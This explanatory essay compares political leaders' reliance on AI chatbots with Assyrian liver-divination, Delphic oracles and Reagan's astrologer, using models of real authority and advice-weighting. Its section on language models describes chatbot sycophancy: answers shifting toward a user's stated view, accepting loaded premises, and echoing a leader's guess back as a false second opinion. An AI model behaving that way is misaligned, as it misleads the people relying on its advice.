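# How Political Leaders Use AI Advice in High-Stakes Decisions, Compared with Oracles, Astrologers and Human Advisers

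## What it means for a leader to delegate a decision to an adviser

Political leaders know much less than they need to when they decide on wars, budgets and epidemics, so they rely on advice. In the widest sense, an adviser is any person, procedure or system that gives a leader an answer, a forecast or a recommendation without having the legal power to decide. This includes finance ministries, intelligence services and the chatbots that some heads of government now say they consult. It also includes divination, the reading of signs such as the marks on a sheep's liver as answers to a question, which the kings of ancient Assyria used in affairs of state. The knowledge behind such advice varies enormously, but leaders can seldom check the advice fully before acting on it, so they may end up signing decisions that an adviser has in effect made.

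### Formal and real authority

The standard terms for this problem come from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997). The paper distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision, whoever signs it. The person with formal authority often lacks real authority. Company boards, for example, rubber-stamp what executives propose, and Aghion and Tirole point out that a country's president really controls only a few of the decisions the executive branch makes.

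A hypothetical prime minister must approve a sanctions list of two hundred foreign companies by midnight. A finance ministry official spent six weeks drawing it up. The prime minister recognises nine of the names, asks about one of them, and signs. She had the right to strike out any company, and she will have to defend the list in parliament, but the official chose the companies.

A leader who approves an adviser's proposal without knowing the best option herself is not necessarily lazy. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can improve their odds only through effort. Some projects are so bad that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing. An uninformed superior therefore does best to approve an informed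 subordinate's proposal, provided that their interests overlap to some degree. The subordinate then has real authority, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If a prime minister works out the best option in 10% of cases and her official does so in 80%, the official effectively decides 72% of them.

The model also explains why leaders stop checking. Let *B* be the value to the superior of her best project, and let α be the share of that value she can expect when the subordinate gets his way. Before the cost of effort, her expected gain is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. The marginal benefit of checking is therefore (1 − α*e*)*B*, which shrinks as the adviser becomes better informed (*e* rises) or closer to her in aims (α rises). An adviser with these qualities can gain real authority without doing anything improper. Heads of government are also often overloaded and pressed for time, which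 leaves them less able to investigate.

But the model assumes that an adviser who has learned nothing prefers to admit it, and oracles and machines may not. A liver-reader can find a sign in any liver, and a chatbot can produce a fluent answer without the knowledge to support it. A leader who assumes such an adviser is well informed will stop checking the advice when it most needs checking. The theory's account of incentives also fits these advisers badly. Aghion and Tirole argue that delegating authority encourages a subordinate to work harder at finding things out. An ambitious official may respond this way, but delegating to a sheep's liver brings no such benefit.

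Aghion and Tirole reserve the word "delegation" for a transfer of the formal right to decide, which an adviser by definition never receives. A leader who delegates a decision to an adviser in the looser sense hands over real authority, openly or by habit, but keeps the formal right. This can happen well before anyone makes a recommendation. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies the distinction to AI systems in companies, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers keep the final sign-off. In the sanctions example, the prime minister could likewise strike names off the list, but she could hardly notice a company that the official had left out.

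### Four uses of advice

Leaders may ask advisers for a fact ("How many divisions are on the far side of the border?"), a forecast ("Will they cross before the spring?") or a choice ("Should we mobilise?"). A leader who has already ordered the mobilisation and then asks the general staff for a paper supporting it wants a justification. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, the psychologist Yaniv (2004) lists similar motives among ordinary people, who seek advice to fill in missing information or to help them weigh options. Yaniv also cites research on accountants, who tend to seek advice on complex audits partly to strengthen the case for their decisions, and notes that asking for advice spreads responsibility for what follows.

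The distinction matters because the advice can go wrong in different ways. A leader can check a fact against a second source immediately but has to wait to check a forecast, and even a year of peace does not refute a single forecast of a 60% chance of war. Whether a recommended choice was right depends partly on what the leader values, so later events alone cannot settle it. When a leader uses advice as a justification, the adviser has almost no real authority over the decision, however prominently the leader cites the advice. Public statements are therefore a poor guide to an adviser's influence, since the advice a leader quotes most often may have mattered least. A single exchange can also move from one use to another, as when a leader asks about the number of divisions and the adviser recommends mobilising.

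### Measuring how far advice moves a person

Psychologists measure the influence of advice with a simple fraction, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a leader puts the chance of war this year at 20%, an adviser says 60%, and the leader settles on 30%. The leader has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the adviser's estimate, so the weight on the advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. The weight would be 0 if the leader had ignored the advice and 1 if the leader had adopted it fully. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) write the same relation as a weighted average, which in this example is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%.

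Yaniv got these numbers by asking students for the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then showing them another student's estimate and asking again. On average, they gave the other student's estimate a weight of 0.27. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a more recent forecasting experiment, found weights of 0.41 for a personal AI system and 0.44 for a human expert.

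The measure makes sense only when the final estimate falls between the first estimate and the advice, as it did in over 95% of Yaniv's cases. A leader who starts at 20%, hears 60% and drops to 10% out of distrust gets a weight of −0.25, which can't be read as a share. Averages can also mislead, because Himmelstein and Budescu model people as sometimes declining advice, sometimes adopting it and sometimes compromising. An average of 0.25 might describe a leader who always moves a little, or one who fully adopts a quarter of the advice and ignores the rest. Finally, the measure can't be applied to a leader who has no view until the adviser speaks, because it requires a first estimate. This leader is Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, whose adviser has the most real authority.

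### How a language model produces an answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, AI systems that developers train on huge amounts of text to produce text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains the process for non-specialists. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the real token a higher probability. After trillions of tokens, the model can assign a probability to every token that might follow any stretch of text. Developers then train it further on example answers and reward the kinds of response that people prefer.

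A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Suppose a leader asks whether a neighbouring state will attack this year, and the reply so far is "The risk is". The model might give "low" a probability of 50%, "rising" 30% and "high" 20%. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares choosing the next word to throwing a dart at random at a line, where each word takes up a length proportional to its probability. A setting called temperature changes these lengths. Here, a temperature of 0.5 would increase the share for "low" to about 66% of the line, and a temperature of 2 would reduce it to about 42%. The model adds the word the dart hits, then computes the next word from the longer text. If the dart hits "high", the sentences that follow will tend to give reasons for thinking the risk is high.

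An AI system can give a leader different briefings in response to the same question, word for word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, lists inconsistent outputs for identical or similar inputs among the current weaknesses of these systems. Newer models generate intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, which has brought large gains in mathematics and science. The gains are clearest where someone can verify each step, and this is seldom possible with a forecast of war.

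Training data also has an end date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but its training data ended in September 2024. A chatbot can search the web for later news, but without a search, its only information about a new crisis is what the user types in.

The wording of a question, its framing, is unusually important because the question is part of the text that the model continues, so different words produce different probabilities from the first token of the reply. "How likely is an attack?" and "What would an attack look like?" may come from the same worry, but the second invites a description of an attack. Order matters as well. Barolo notes that models tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of a long input than to the middle, so material in the middle of a forty-page briefing may get less weight. Measured effects of phrasing come mostly from exam-style tests. In *Are We Evaluating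 Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording only the correct option in multiple-choice questions raised scores by 5 to 9 points, although the questions tested the same knowledge. Policy questions are less tightly defined than exam questions and leave more room for wording to matter, though that test does not measure how much.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the person asking. Politeness alone does not count. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that an answer is sycophantic only when the user gives a cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the answer gets worse as a result. A leader who types "I am convinced that sanctions will work, do you agree?" has given a cue. An aide could check for a shift by asking the chatbot whether sanctions will work, without stating the leader's view. A chatbot can also accept a premise buried in the question. If a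 leader asks which sanctions will force the other side to yield, it may list some without warning that perhaps none will. *PARROT* (2025) counts this acceptance of the user's frame among the forms of sycophancy that researchers have tested for.

Researchers disagree about why AI models tend to agree with their users. The usual explanation is that people rate agreeable answers more highly, and training on those ratings teaches models to agree. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that the tendency arises mainly in earlier training on raw text and example answers, and that the ratings play a secondary part. If that is right, collecting better ratings will not be enough to fix it.

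Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists who work with AI, describes a clean way to measure it by counting the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act names the bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of it, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even after seeing it outperform them. Experiments are needed to determine which error a busy official is more likely to make.

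Sycophancy and automation bias can reinforce each other. Suppose the leader who puts the chance of war at 20% mentions that figure to a chatbot, the chatbot answers 25%, and the leader adopts the chatbot's estimate. The weight of advice is 1, the highest possible, yet the leader has moved only five percentage points. The chatbot may have done little more than repeat the leader's original guess, which now appears to have the support of a second opinion.

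### Four questions to ask of any case

Analysis of any case starts with what the leader asked, including the exact words if they survive, any papers that went with them, and which of the four uses the leader had in mind. The next step is to establish what the adviser answered, rather than how the leader later summarized it. For a chatbot, this requires a saved copy of the answer, because asking again may produce a different one.

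The third question is what would have happened without the advice, and the fourth is who could check it and who answered for the result. A signature does not prove that anyone checked. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a useful standard for scientific work: human approval is substantive only when the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation. The prime minister with the sanctions list could override the recommendation but had no time to inspect the evidence. A parliament can summon a minister or an official to answer for the result, but it cannot usefully question a language model or a liver read for omens.

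The third question is the hardest to settle because nobody observes what the leader would have decided without the advice. Yaniv could measure influence because he recorded each student's first estimate before showing the advice. Leaders rarely leave such a record, and they recall their earlier views after they know how things turned out. They also hear several advisers in the same week, often with similar advice, so removing one might have changed nothing. Accounts from those involved may also be biased, since an adviser gains by claiming influence, and a leader may understate it after a success or exaggerate it after a disaster.

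A dated draft from before the consultation can help show whether advice influenced a decision, by standing in for the leader's missing first estimate. A sudden change of timing or wording that matches the advice and nothing else in the file is a strong sign of influence, and so is a decision that the leader's other advisers opposed. Even if the advice changed the decision, it may not have changed the outcome, because the other side in a war or negotiation might have done the same thing anyway.

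## Oracles and liver-reading in ancient Assyria and Greece

In the seventh century BC, the kings of Assyria ruled most of the Near East from Nineveh, in what is now northern Iraq. Before sending out an army or appointing an official, they often asked the sun god Šamaš whether the plan would succeed. Specialists looked for his answer in the entrails of a slaughtered sheep, especially the liver. Clay tablets with these questions survive from the reigns of Esarhaddon and his son Assurbanipal. Oracc's *Queries to the Sungod* (2020), an online edition based on a 1990 book by the Assyriologist Ivan Starr, contains 353 of them. They are unusually good evidence about advice because they record the leader's question from the time he asked it, and some also list what the diviners found. The most famous Greek consultations are known from stories that Herodotus wrote down a generation or more later.

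### A question to the sun god

A consultation began with a written question that the god could answer with yes or no. Many military questions also specified a number of days within which the event would happen. Oracc's *Queries Relating to Asia Minor and Cappadocia (Reign of Esarhaddon)* lists one under the modern title "Will the Chief Eunuch Drive Mugallu away from a Fortress of Melid?" The chief eunuch was a senior commander, and Mugallu was a hostile ruler in what is now eastern Turkey. Here Esarhaddon wanted a forecast, but in other queries he wanted help with a choice, such as whether to besiege one of Mugallu's fortresses or send a messenger to a neighbouring land.

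One tablet, Oracc's *Giving a Princess in Marriage to Bartatua, King of the Scythians*, is about Bartatua's request, sent by messenger, for an Assyrian princess. The question was whether Bartatua would speak honest words of peace, keep the treaty and do what pleased Esarhaddon if Esarhaddon agreed to the marriage. The query has no time limit. Advice like this can't always be checked. If the answer was no and the princess stayed at home, nobody could find out whether Bartatua would have kept his word.

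The diviner then asked the god to disregard a list of possible faults. An unclean person might have come near the place, the ram might be defective, the man who touched its forehead might be wearing his ordinary soiled clothes, or the diviner might have jumbled the words. After repeating the question, he asked Šamaš to place favourable signs in the ram. Such a leading question could not change the sheep's liver, but the diviner reading the liver could give an answer that agreed with the question, as a chatbot might.

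*Telling the Future* (Maul, 2015) explains how a diviner read a liver. The diviner went round it counter-clockwise and checked about a dozen parts, including the gall bladder and several furrows. An undamaged part was a good sign. He also looked for holes, warts, bubbles and other marks, many of them left by parasites, and gave each a value according to its type and position. The right side of each part stood for support for the plan, the middle for a kindly fate, and the left for the forces against the plan. A good mark on the right or in the middle therefore favoured the plan, but one on the left counted against it because it strengthened the opposition. Bad marks had the opposite effect, so a hole on the left favoured the plan.

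The diviner then added up the signs. If the good ones outnumbered the bad, the plan could go ahead. Wilhelmi, in *Materiality and Reality of the Communication of Divine Will*, cites a report whose author found five "afflictions" and no positive signs, and concluded that the answer was unfavourable. However, a few special signs could reverse the result or cancel the consultation.

Finally, the diviners repeated the reading on another animal. Hallo's *Before Tea Leaves* (2005) reports that they might use two or three animals to reach a clear majority of omens. On the Bartatua tablet, the first ram had a forked "path" (one of the furrows), a fissure in the gall bladder, a twisted piece of flesh and 16 coils in its colon. The second had 14 coils, a normal heart and fewer obvious defects. The tablet has no verdict, and historians do not know whether the marriage took place.

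Assurbanipal used the same procedure to judge people. Starr (1990), in *Will Sin-tabni-uṣur Side with Šamaš-šumu-ukin?*, translates a damaged query about an appointment, in which the king asks whether an official will turn against him and join Šamaš-šumu-ukin, the king's brother, who ruled Babylon and rebelled in 652 BC. An official's loyalty in a civil war is difficult to judge from his past conduct, so a king might want a source of information outside his court.

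### How kings checked their diviners

The Assyriologist Karen Radner, in her 2011 work on royal decision-making, places the scholars beside the magnates, the high officials who governed provinces and commanded armies. An Assyrian king therefore had other advice to weigh against liver readings. But he could not realistically master the scholars' material himself. Wilhelmi notes that the omen collections ran to as many as 10,000 entries, in wording so obscure that it needed commentaries. Reports on signs in the sky arrived from all over the empire, and a chief scholar probably condensed them before they reached the king. This gave the chief scholar considerable authority, since he could decide which warnings the king heard.

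The kings knew that their experts could be wrong or dishonest. One scholar admitted that he had falsified a liver reading under duress. Others quarrelled over what they had seen, and one warned the king that a rival's omen was a lie. Wilhelmi describes two main safeguards: scholars swore an oath to the king, and the king gave the same task to more than one of them. The catalogue entry for a query about an invasion by the king of Urartu, a kingdom to the north, lists eight legible names of diviners. Scholars could also lose their careers, and one complained in a letter that he had to make bricks instead of practising his profession.

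A cleverer safeguard was to hide the king's plan from the diviner. *Who Will Appear Before the City?*, a collection of Starr's translations, includes a query in which Esarhaddon had his plan written on papyrus and laid before the god. The diviner could ask whether the plan would succeed without necessarily reading it. If he did not know the plan, he could not bias the answer to suit himself or his friends.

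The best-known check appears in a text about Sennacherib, Esarhaddon's father. Sennacherib's father, Sargon, had died in battle abroad and the Assyrians could not bury him at home, which was a terrible omen. Sennacherib wanted to know what sin had caused it. *The Early Iron Age Revival of State V* (2018) reproduces a translation in which he divides his diviners into groups, so that they cannot approach or speak to one another, and then puts his question. The tablet is damaged, and modern editors have restored some of the key words. The text is probably not Sennacherib's own report. Tadmor, Landsberger and Parpola, who edited it in 1989, argued that someone composed it in Esarhaddon's reign, when it would have helped to justify his religious policy towards Babylon. Even if the scene is invented, its author expected readers to understand why a king would separate his experts.

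An inscription in a collection hosted by Hugging Face, almost certainly one of Esarhaddon's, describes a similar precaution. To learn which city's workshop should make new statues of the gods, the king placed separate lists of craftsmen before the diviners. He reports that the omens all favored Aššur, the old Assyrian religious capital.

The value of this unanimity depends on whether the groups examined the same sheep, which neither text makes clear. If they did, agreement shows that they had learned the same rules and applied them honestly, but not that the rules were correct. If each group had its own sheep, and favourable livers were as common as unfavourable ones, all four groups would agree only one time in eight. If groups with separate sheep agreed every time, the king should have suspected that the diviners were still talking to one another.

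### Why a second sheep added nothing

Repetition can reduce error only if each reading contains some information. Suppose Esarhaddon thinks there is a 30% chance that Bartatua will keep a treaty, and suppose that a liver looks favourable half the time whatever Bartatua intends. In 100 such cases, Bartatua would keep the treaty in 30 and break it in 70. The first liver would be favourable in 15 of the 30 and in 35 of the 70, so Bartatua would keep the treaty in 15 of the 50 favourable cases, which is still 30%. Each further reading would halve both groups again, so the chance would still be 30% after ten favourable livers in a row.

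Suppose Esarhaddon has a spy who judges such matters correctly 70% of the time. The spy reports good faith in 21 of the 30 cases where Bartatua is honest and in 21 of the 70 where he is not, so a favourable report raises the chance that Bartatua is honest from 30% to 50%. If a second, equally accurate spy independently agrees, the chance rises to 70%.

The general rule is:

odds after *n* favourable readings = odds before × (*p* ÷ *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

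Here *p* is the probability of a favourable reading when the true answer is yes, and *q* is the probability when it is no. For each spy, *p* ÷ *q* is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, and each independent favourable report multiplies the odds by that amount. For the liver, *p* and *q* are equal, so the ratio is 1 and repeated readings leave the odds unchanged.

Repeated readings could still make a king more confident, because two meaningless readings agree half the time and agreement feels like confirmation. Repetition could also help him get his way. Maul points out that after a bad verdict the court could revise a detail of the plan and submit it again. If each attempt had an even chance of approval, a king willing to try three versions would succeed 87.5% of the time, though the extra readings would take time and use up more sheep.

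### Croesus and the wooden wall

The biblical scholar Martti Nissinen treats divination across the Near East and the eastern Mediterranean as one family of practices for guiding decisions. The Greeks read livers too, especially on military campaigns. A Greek city with a serious public question, however, might send envoys to an oracle, a sanctuary where a god answered through a human speaker or a sign. The most prestigious was Apollo's sanctuary at Delphi, where a priestess, the Pythia, gave the replies.

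In the first book of his *Histories*, written in the fifth century BC, Herodotus tells how Croesus tested the oracles. Croesus was the rich king of Lydia, in what is now western Turkey, and in the 540s BC he was worried about the growing power of Persia. He sent envoys to seven oracles with orders to ask, on the hundredth day after they left, what he was doing at that moment. On that day, he boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze cauldron. According to Herodotus, the Pythia, the priestess at Delphi, described the smell of the tortoise and lamb, and Croesus judged that the oracle of Amphiaraus had also passed the test.

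Croesus then sent enormous gifts to Delphi and asked whether he should make war on Persia and whether he should find allies. Both of the trusted oracles answered that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked, and advised him to ally with the strongest of the Greeks. He attacked and lost, destroying his own empire. When he later complained, the Pythia replied that he had only himself to blame, because he had not understood the answer or asked which empire the god meant.

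The test had one merit, that Croesus knew the right answer and the oracles did not. But he tested them on a present fact and then trusted them with a forecast and a choice, and getting the fact right would have been poor evidence that they could help with either. The fatal reply would also have been hard to prove wrong, because in a war between two empires one is quite likely to fall, and the priests could claim success whichever it was.

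Historians have good reason to doubt that any of this happened. A lucky guess about a tortoise and a lamb is hard to believe, and Delphi had a motive to embellish the story, because Croesus's gold was still on display there and visitors might have wondered why the god had failed such a generous donor.

Herodotus's seventh book describes a consultation whose advice the Athenians debated in public. In about 480 BC, as a huge Persian army approached, Athens sent envoys to Delphi, where the Pythia told them to flee to the ends of the earth. A prominent Delphian advised them to go back as suppliants and ask for a better answer. This time the Pythia said that only a "wooden wall" would remain unsacked. She ended by telling "divine Salamis", an island near Athens, that it would destroy the children of women.

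The envoys wrote this down and took it home to the assembly. Some older citizens thought the wooden wall was the thorn hedge that had once surrounded the Acropolis, the city's citadel. Others took it to mean the fleet. The professional interpreters accepted that it meant ships, but they thought the last lines predicted an Athenian defeat at Salamis, and they advised the people to abandon the country and settle elsewhere. The politician Themistocles argued that the god would have called Salamis cruel, not divine, if the Athenians were going to die there. The assembly preferred his reading. The few Athenians who had barricaded themselves on the Acropolis behind planks and doors died there, and the Greek fleet later defeated the Persians at Salamis.

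If Herodotus is right, the assembly kept its authority. It heard an ambiguous answer, listened to the experts, and rejected their advice in favour of a politician's. Whether the oracle changed the decision is much less clear. A few years earlier, Themistocles had persuaded the Athenians to spend a windfall from the city's silver mines on a large fleet, and they were likely to use it anyway. The oracle's answer may have mattered more in persuading people to leave their homes.

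### What the records show

In *The Delphic Oracle* (1978), the classicist Joseph Fontenrose tried to separate the oracle's genuine responses from the legendary ones. He catalogued 535 responses and sorted them mainly by how soon after the supposed event the first surviving source was written.

| Type of response | What it means | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | First recorded by a writer or inscription of roughly the same period | 75 |
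| Quasi-historical | Set in historical times but first recorded later | 268 |
| Legendary | Set in the mythical past | 176 |
| Fictional | Invented by authors for literary works | 16 |

Only 14% of the responses in Fontenrose's catalogue are in the historical group. Most of these are plain instructions or approvals, often about sacrifices and cults, while the riddles and startling predictions come overwhelmingly from the other groups. Fontenrose placed both Croesus's answers and the wooden wall among the quasi-historical responses, though other historians are more willing to believe that something like the wooden wall consultation took place. His catalogue is also biased toward religious rulings, because cities carved these on stone to make them last and had less reason to publish a secret question about a war.

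An Athenian decree of 352/1 BC, which survives as an inscription, dealt with some sacred land on the border with Megara. Athens could not decide whether to lease the land to farmers and spend the rent on a sanctuary building, or leave it untilled for the goddesses Demeter and Persephone. The secretary of the council wrote the two options on identical pieces of tin. An official rolled each one up, wrapped it in wool, and dropped both into a bronze jar in front of the people. He shook the jar, then drew out one piece for a gold jar and put the other in a silver jar. Officials sealed both jars, and any citizen could add his own seal.

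Three envoys then went to Delphi and asked whether Athens should follow the writing in the gold jar or the silver one. Neither they nor the Pythia knew which option was in which jar. When the envoys came back, the Athenians opened the jars in public. Ancient historians report that the god preferred to leave the land untilled.

The Athenian procedure was better designed than Esarhaddon's papyrus because Athens concealed the options even from its own envoys, so nobody could bribe the Pythia to favour the farmers. But it also prevented her from using anything she might have known about the land or the dispute, so unless a god was guiding her choice, it was an expensive coin toss. That was perhaps good enough for this question, since both options were tolerable and the Athenians mainly needed an answer that no faction could accuse another of fixing.

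### Nicias and the eclipse

A sign could do far more damage in war. In 413 BC, an Athenian expedition was failing to take Syracuse, in Sicily. Nicias, one of its commanders, had long resisted calls to leave, partly because he feared punishment at home. Sickness in the camp and enemy reinforcements finally changed his mind. The army secretly prepared to sail, but on 27 August there was an eclipse of the moon.

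Thucydides, an Athenian general of the same period, describes what followed in Book 7 of his *History of the Peloponnesian War*. Most of the soldiers took the eclipse as a warning and urged the generals to wait. Nicias, whom Thucydides considered rather too fond of divination, refused even to discuss leaving until "thrice nine days" had passed, as the seers prescribed. The Syracusans used the time to defeat the Athenian fleet and block the harbour. The Athenians tried to escape overland, but the enemy destroyed the army on the way, executed Nicias and held about 7,000 prisoners, many of whom died in the stone quarries.

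The influence of the advice is unusually clear here because the generals had already decided to go, the eclipse came just before they were due to sail, and the delay matched the number of days the seers had prescribed. Modern leaders have also consulted astrologers about timing. The seers do not deserve all the blame, though, since the soldiers wanted to wait as well and Nicias's earlier reluctance had already wasted valuable time. Plutarch, who wrote about five centuries later, adds that Nicias's usual seer had recently died and that other authorities thought an eclipse favoured people who were fleeing. If so, Nicias could have found a respectable religious argument for sailing that night.

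### Why states kept consulting

Maul argues that a method of prediction can succeed politically even if it cannot predict anything, as long as most people believe in it and it rarely interferes with sensible decisions. Nicias's delay failed the second condition. Maul also treats Mesopotamia's three thousand years of dominance as proof that this kind of decision-making worked, which seems too strong. The Mesopotamians' neighbours and enemies used divination too, so it can hardly explain who won, and the Assyrian empire collapsed within about twenty years of Assurbanipal's death while it still had diviners.

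The anthropologist Omar Khayyam Moore suggested in 1957 that the lack of information in omens might be useful. His example was the Naskapi of Labrador, who heated the shoulder blade of a caribou over a fire and read the cracks to decide where to hunt. Hunters who always return to the last good spot become predictable, and the animals learn to avoid them. The cracks would send hunters in more random directions. An army has similar reasons to be unpredictable. If a defender knows that the Assyrians always come through the easier of two passes, he can put his whole force there.

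Moore offered this as a hypothesis, without hunting records to test it, and it fits the Assyrian queries badly. Esarhaddon used the liver to approve or reject a plan his court had already made, not to choose between two passes. A random veto does little to confuse an enemy, and it blocks good plans as often as bad ones. The Athenian jars did randomise a choice, but it concerned farmers and goddesses, not an enemy trying to predict where Athens would attack.

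Robert Parker's explanation in *Greek States and Greek Oracles* (1985) fits the jars better. An outside authority could give a divided community a decision that the losing side could accept without losing face, and could relieve the leaders of some of the responsibility. Peter Leeson's *Oracles* (2014) develops a similar idea with a formal model of the Azande of central Africa, who consulted an oracle by feeding poison to chickens. Neighbours had many petty quarrels that no court could usefully settle. If both sides accepted the oracle's verdict, they could end a quarrel without fighting over who should give way.

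Maul adds that a bad omen could start an argument as well as end one. After an unfavourable reading, the king's counsellors had to discuss the plan again, and they could question it, or even the king's own conduct, without openly defying him. The Assyriologist Parsa Daneshmand, who appears on the podcast Thin End of the Wedge, also connects divination with decision-making by consensus. Prompting such discussion may have been the most useful effect of liver-reading, since a random "no" contains no information about Bartatua but can give a nervous official the chance to say what he already knows about him.

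All of these benefits depend on belief. An omen cannot protect a counsellor if the king thinks the marks on a sheep's liver are due to chance, and a faction that thinks the Pythia is guessing has no special reason to accept defeat. This leaves the question of how people kept believing in procedures that must often have failed.

In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande gave poison to one chicken, then to a second with the question reversed, so that a consistent answer required one bird to live and the other to die. They knew that the oracle sometimes gave contradictory or wrong answers, but they had plenty of ways to explain these without blaming the oracle. Someone might have gathered the wrong poison, broken a taboo or used witchcraft. Hallo finds the same habit in Mesopotamia, where a bad outcome never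 counted against the prediction. The Assyrian list of faults to disregard was meant to rule out several such excuses in advance, but it also shows how many there were.

Hong and Henrich, in a 2021 article on the cultural evolution of divination, add that people underreport failures. Suppose diviners make 100 yes-or-no forecasts and are right about 50. If people repeat 90% of the successes and only 30% of the failures, the next generation hears of 45 successes and 15 failures, and the diviners appear to be right 75% of the time. This can happen without anyone lying, because successes make better stories and a diviner whose forecast has failed is unlikely to advertise it. Careful written records could correct the error, but most of the responses in Fontenrose's catalogue were not recorded when they were supposedly given.

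Belief in divination could survive even a public failure. Thucydides writes that when news of the disaster in Sicily reached Athens, the people were furious with the politicians who had promoted the expedition, as though they had not voted for it themselves, and with the seers and oracle-sellers who had encouraged them to hope for victory. Yet the Athenians kept consulting oracles, and about sixty years later they sealed pieces of tin in jars to send a question to Delphi.

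## Secret private advisers in modern democracies: Reagan's astrologer and Park Geun-hye's confidante

Athenian citizens knew when their city had consulted Delphi and could debate the answer in the assembly. Voters in modern democracies also expect to know roughly who advises their leaders, because ministers and senior officials hold named posts and a legislature can usually question them. But two elected presidents had private advisers whose roles the public did not know about. In the 1980s, the San Francisco astrologer Joan Quigley influenced the schedule of the American president Ronald Reagan. Three decades later, Choi Soon-sil, an old friend of the South Korean president Park Geun-hye, edited state papers and recommended people for public office. After the public learned of these advisers, Reagan faced some ridicule but finished his term, and Park was removed from office.

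### How astrology reached the White House schedule

On 30 March 1981, a gunman shot and nearly killed Reagan outside a Washington hotel. His wife, Nancy Reagan, was terrified of another attack and turned to the astrologer Joan Quigley for warnings about dangerous days. The two women spoke by telephone almost daily for seven years, according to the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, which holds Quigley's papers. Quigley said she received a fixed monthly sum through Nancy Reagan's friend Betsy Bloomingdale, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anticipating Nancy's Book, Astrologer Reaffirms Stake in Reagans' Stardom*.

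Quigley drew up horoscopes and told Nancy Reagan which days and hours were favourable. The first lady then asked the president's staff to move or cancel events. From 1985 to early 1987 these requests went to Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff. Regan knew that an astrologer was behind them, but Time's *Nancy Reagan's Astrologer* says he never learned her name while in the job. He was responsible for the schedule but had no way to question the person shaping it.

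Regan kept a colour-coded calendar on his desk, with good days in green and bad days in red. The Paris Review (2018) reproduces the warnings for early 1986 from his memoir. The entry for 20 January advised against anything outside the White House because of a "possible attempt", presumably on Reagan's life. The entries for 10 to 25 March ruled out trips, outside activities or public appearances, and the instruction for 21 to 28 April was to stay home. The warnings cover 46 of the 103 days from 16 January to 28 April.

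The most famous event linked to Quigley is the signing of the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their medium-range nuclear missiles. In NZ Skeptics (1989), a White House official says Nancy Reagan insisted on 1:36 p.m. for the ceremony. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Denies Astrology Influenced His Decisions* mentions a newspaper report that gave the time as 1:30, and notes that the president's spokesman, Marlin Fitzwater, claimed no detailed knowledge of it. Regan could not settle the matter because he had left the White House nine months earlier. The historian Savranskaya (2018), in *The Washington summit, 1987*, accepts that the ceremony took place at exactly the time the astrologer chose. Nancy Reagan probably fixed the hour on Quigley's advice, though the exact minute is uncertain.

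The evidence for other events is weaker. In a 1988 profile of Quigley, reproduced on the blog Afflictor, fellow astrologers admire the timing of Reagan's moves, including the American bombing of Libya. According to the profile, they noticed this by the end of his first term, but the raid happened more than a year later. Reagan ordered it after a bomb exploded on 5 April 1986 in a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, and the aircraft struck on the night of 14 April. Regan's calendar has no warning for that date, but it marks only two of the fourteen days after the nightclub bombing, so a raid planned without astrology would have had about an 86% chance of falling on an unmarked day.

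### Three memoirs and their motives

Much of the public story comes from three memoirs, and each author had a grudge or a reputation to protect. Regan's *For the Record* (1988) revealed the arrangement. He had clashed with Nancy Reagan and lost his job in February 1987, just after an official inquiry into secret arms sales to Iran (the Iran-Contra affair) blamed him for chaos in the White House. He had reason to embarrass her, and an astrologer's meddling made his own management look better. But the White House soon confirmed the core of his story. The Los Angeles Times' *Regan Lashes Back at President Over Ouster* quotes Fitzwater as saying that Nancy Reagan had "every right to consult an astrologer".

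Regan's boldest claim was that the Reagans cleared "virtually every major move and decision" with the astrologer while he was chief of staff. Regan's own calendar gives some reason to doubt this. President Reagan flew to Grenada on 20 February 1986, the first day of a week marked "be careful". On 16 March, which the calendar calls "very bad", he gave a televised address asking Congress for money for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Quigley may have approved a particular hour on a bad day, and a speech from the Oval Office put Reagan in little danger. Still, someone who read only the calendar would not have expected the trip or the speech.

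In *My Turn* (1989), Nancy Reagan played down the astrology, presenting it as a comfort to a frightened wife and saying that it affected only the timing of events. WordDisk's *Joan Quigley* quotes her verdict that "nobody was hurt by it—except, possibly, me". Her admission that she consulted Quigley is credible because it embarrassed her, but she had an obvious interest in denying that the advice reached policy. Nobody shot Reagan again, but the rest of his presidency would probably have passed without another shooting even without astrology, since gunmen had shot five sitting presidents in the 192 years up to 1981, about one every 38 years.

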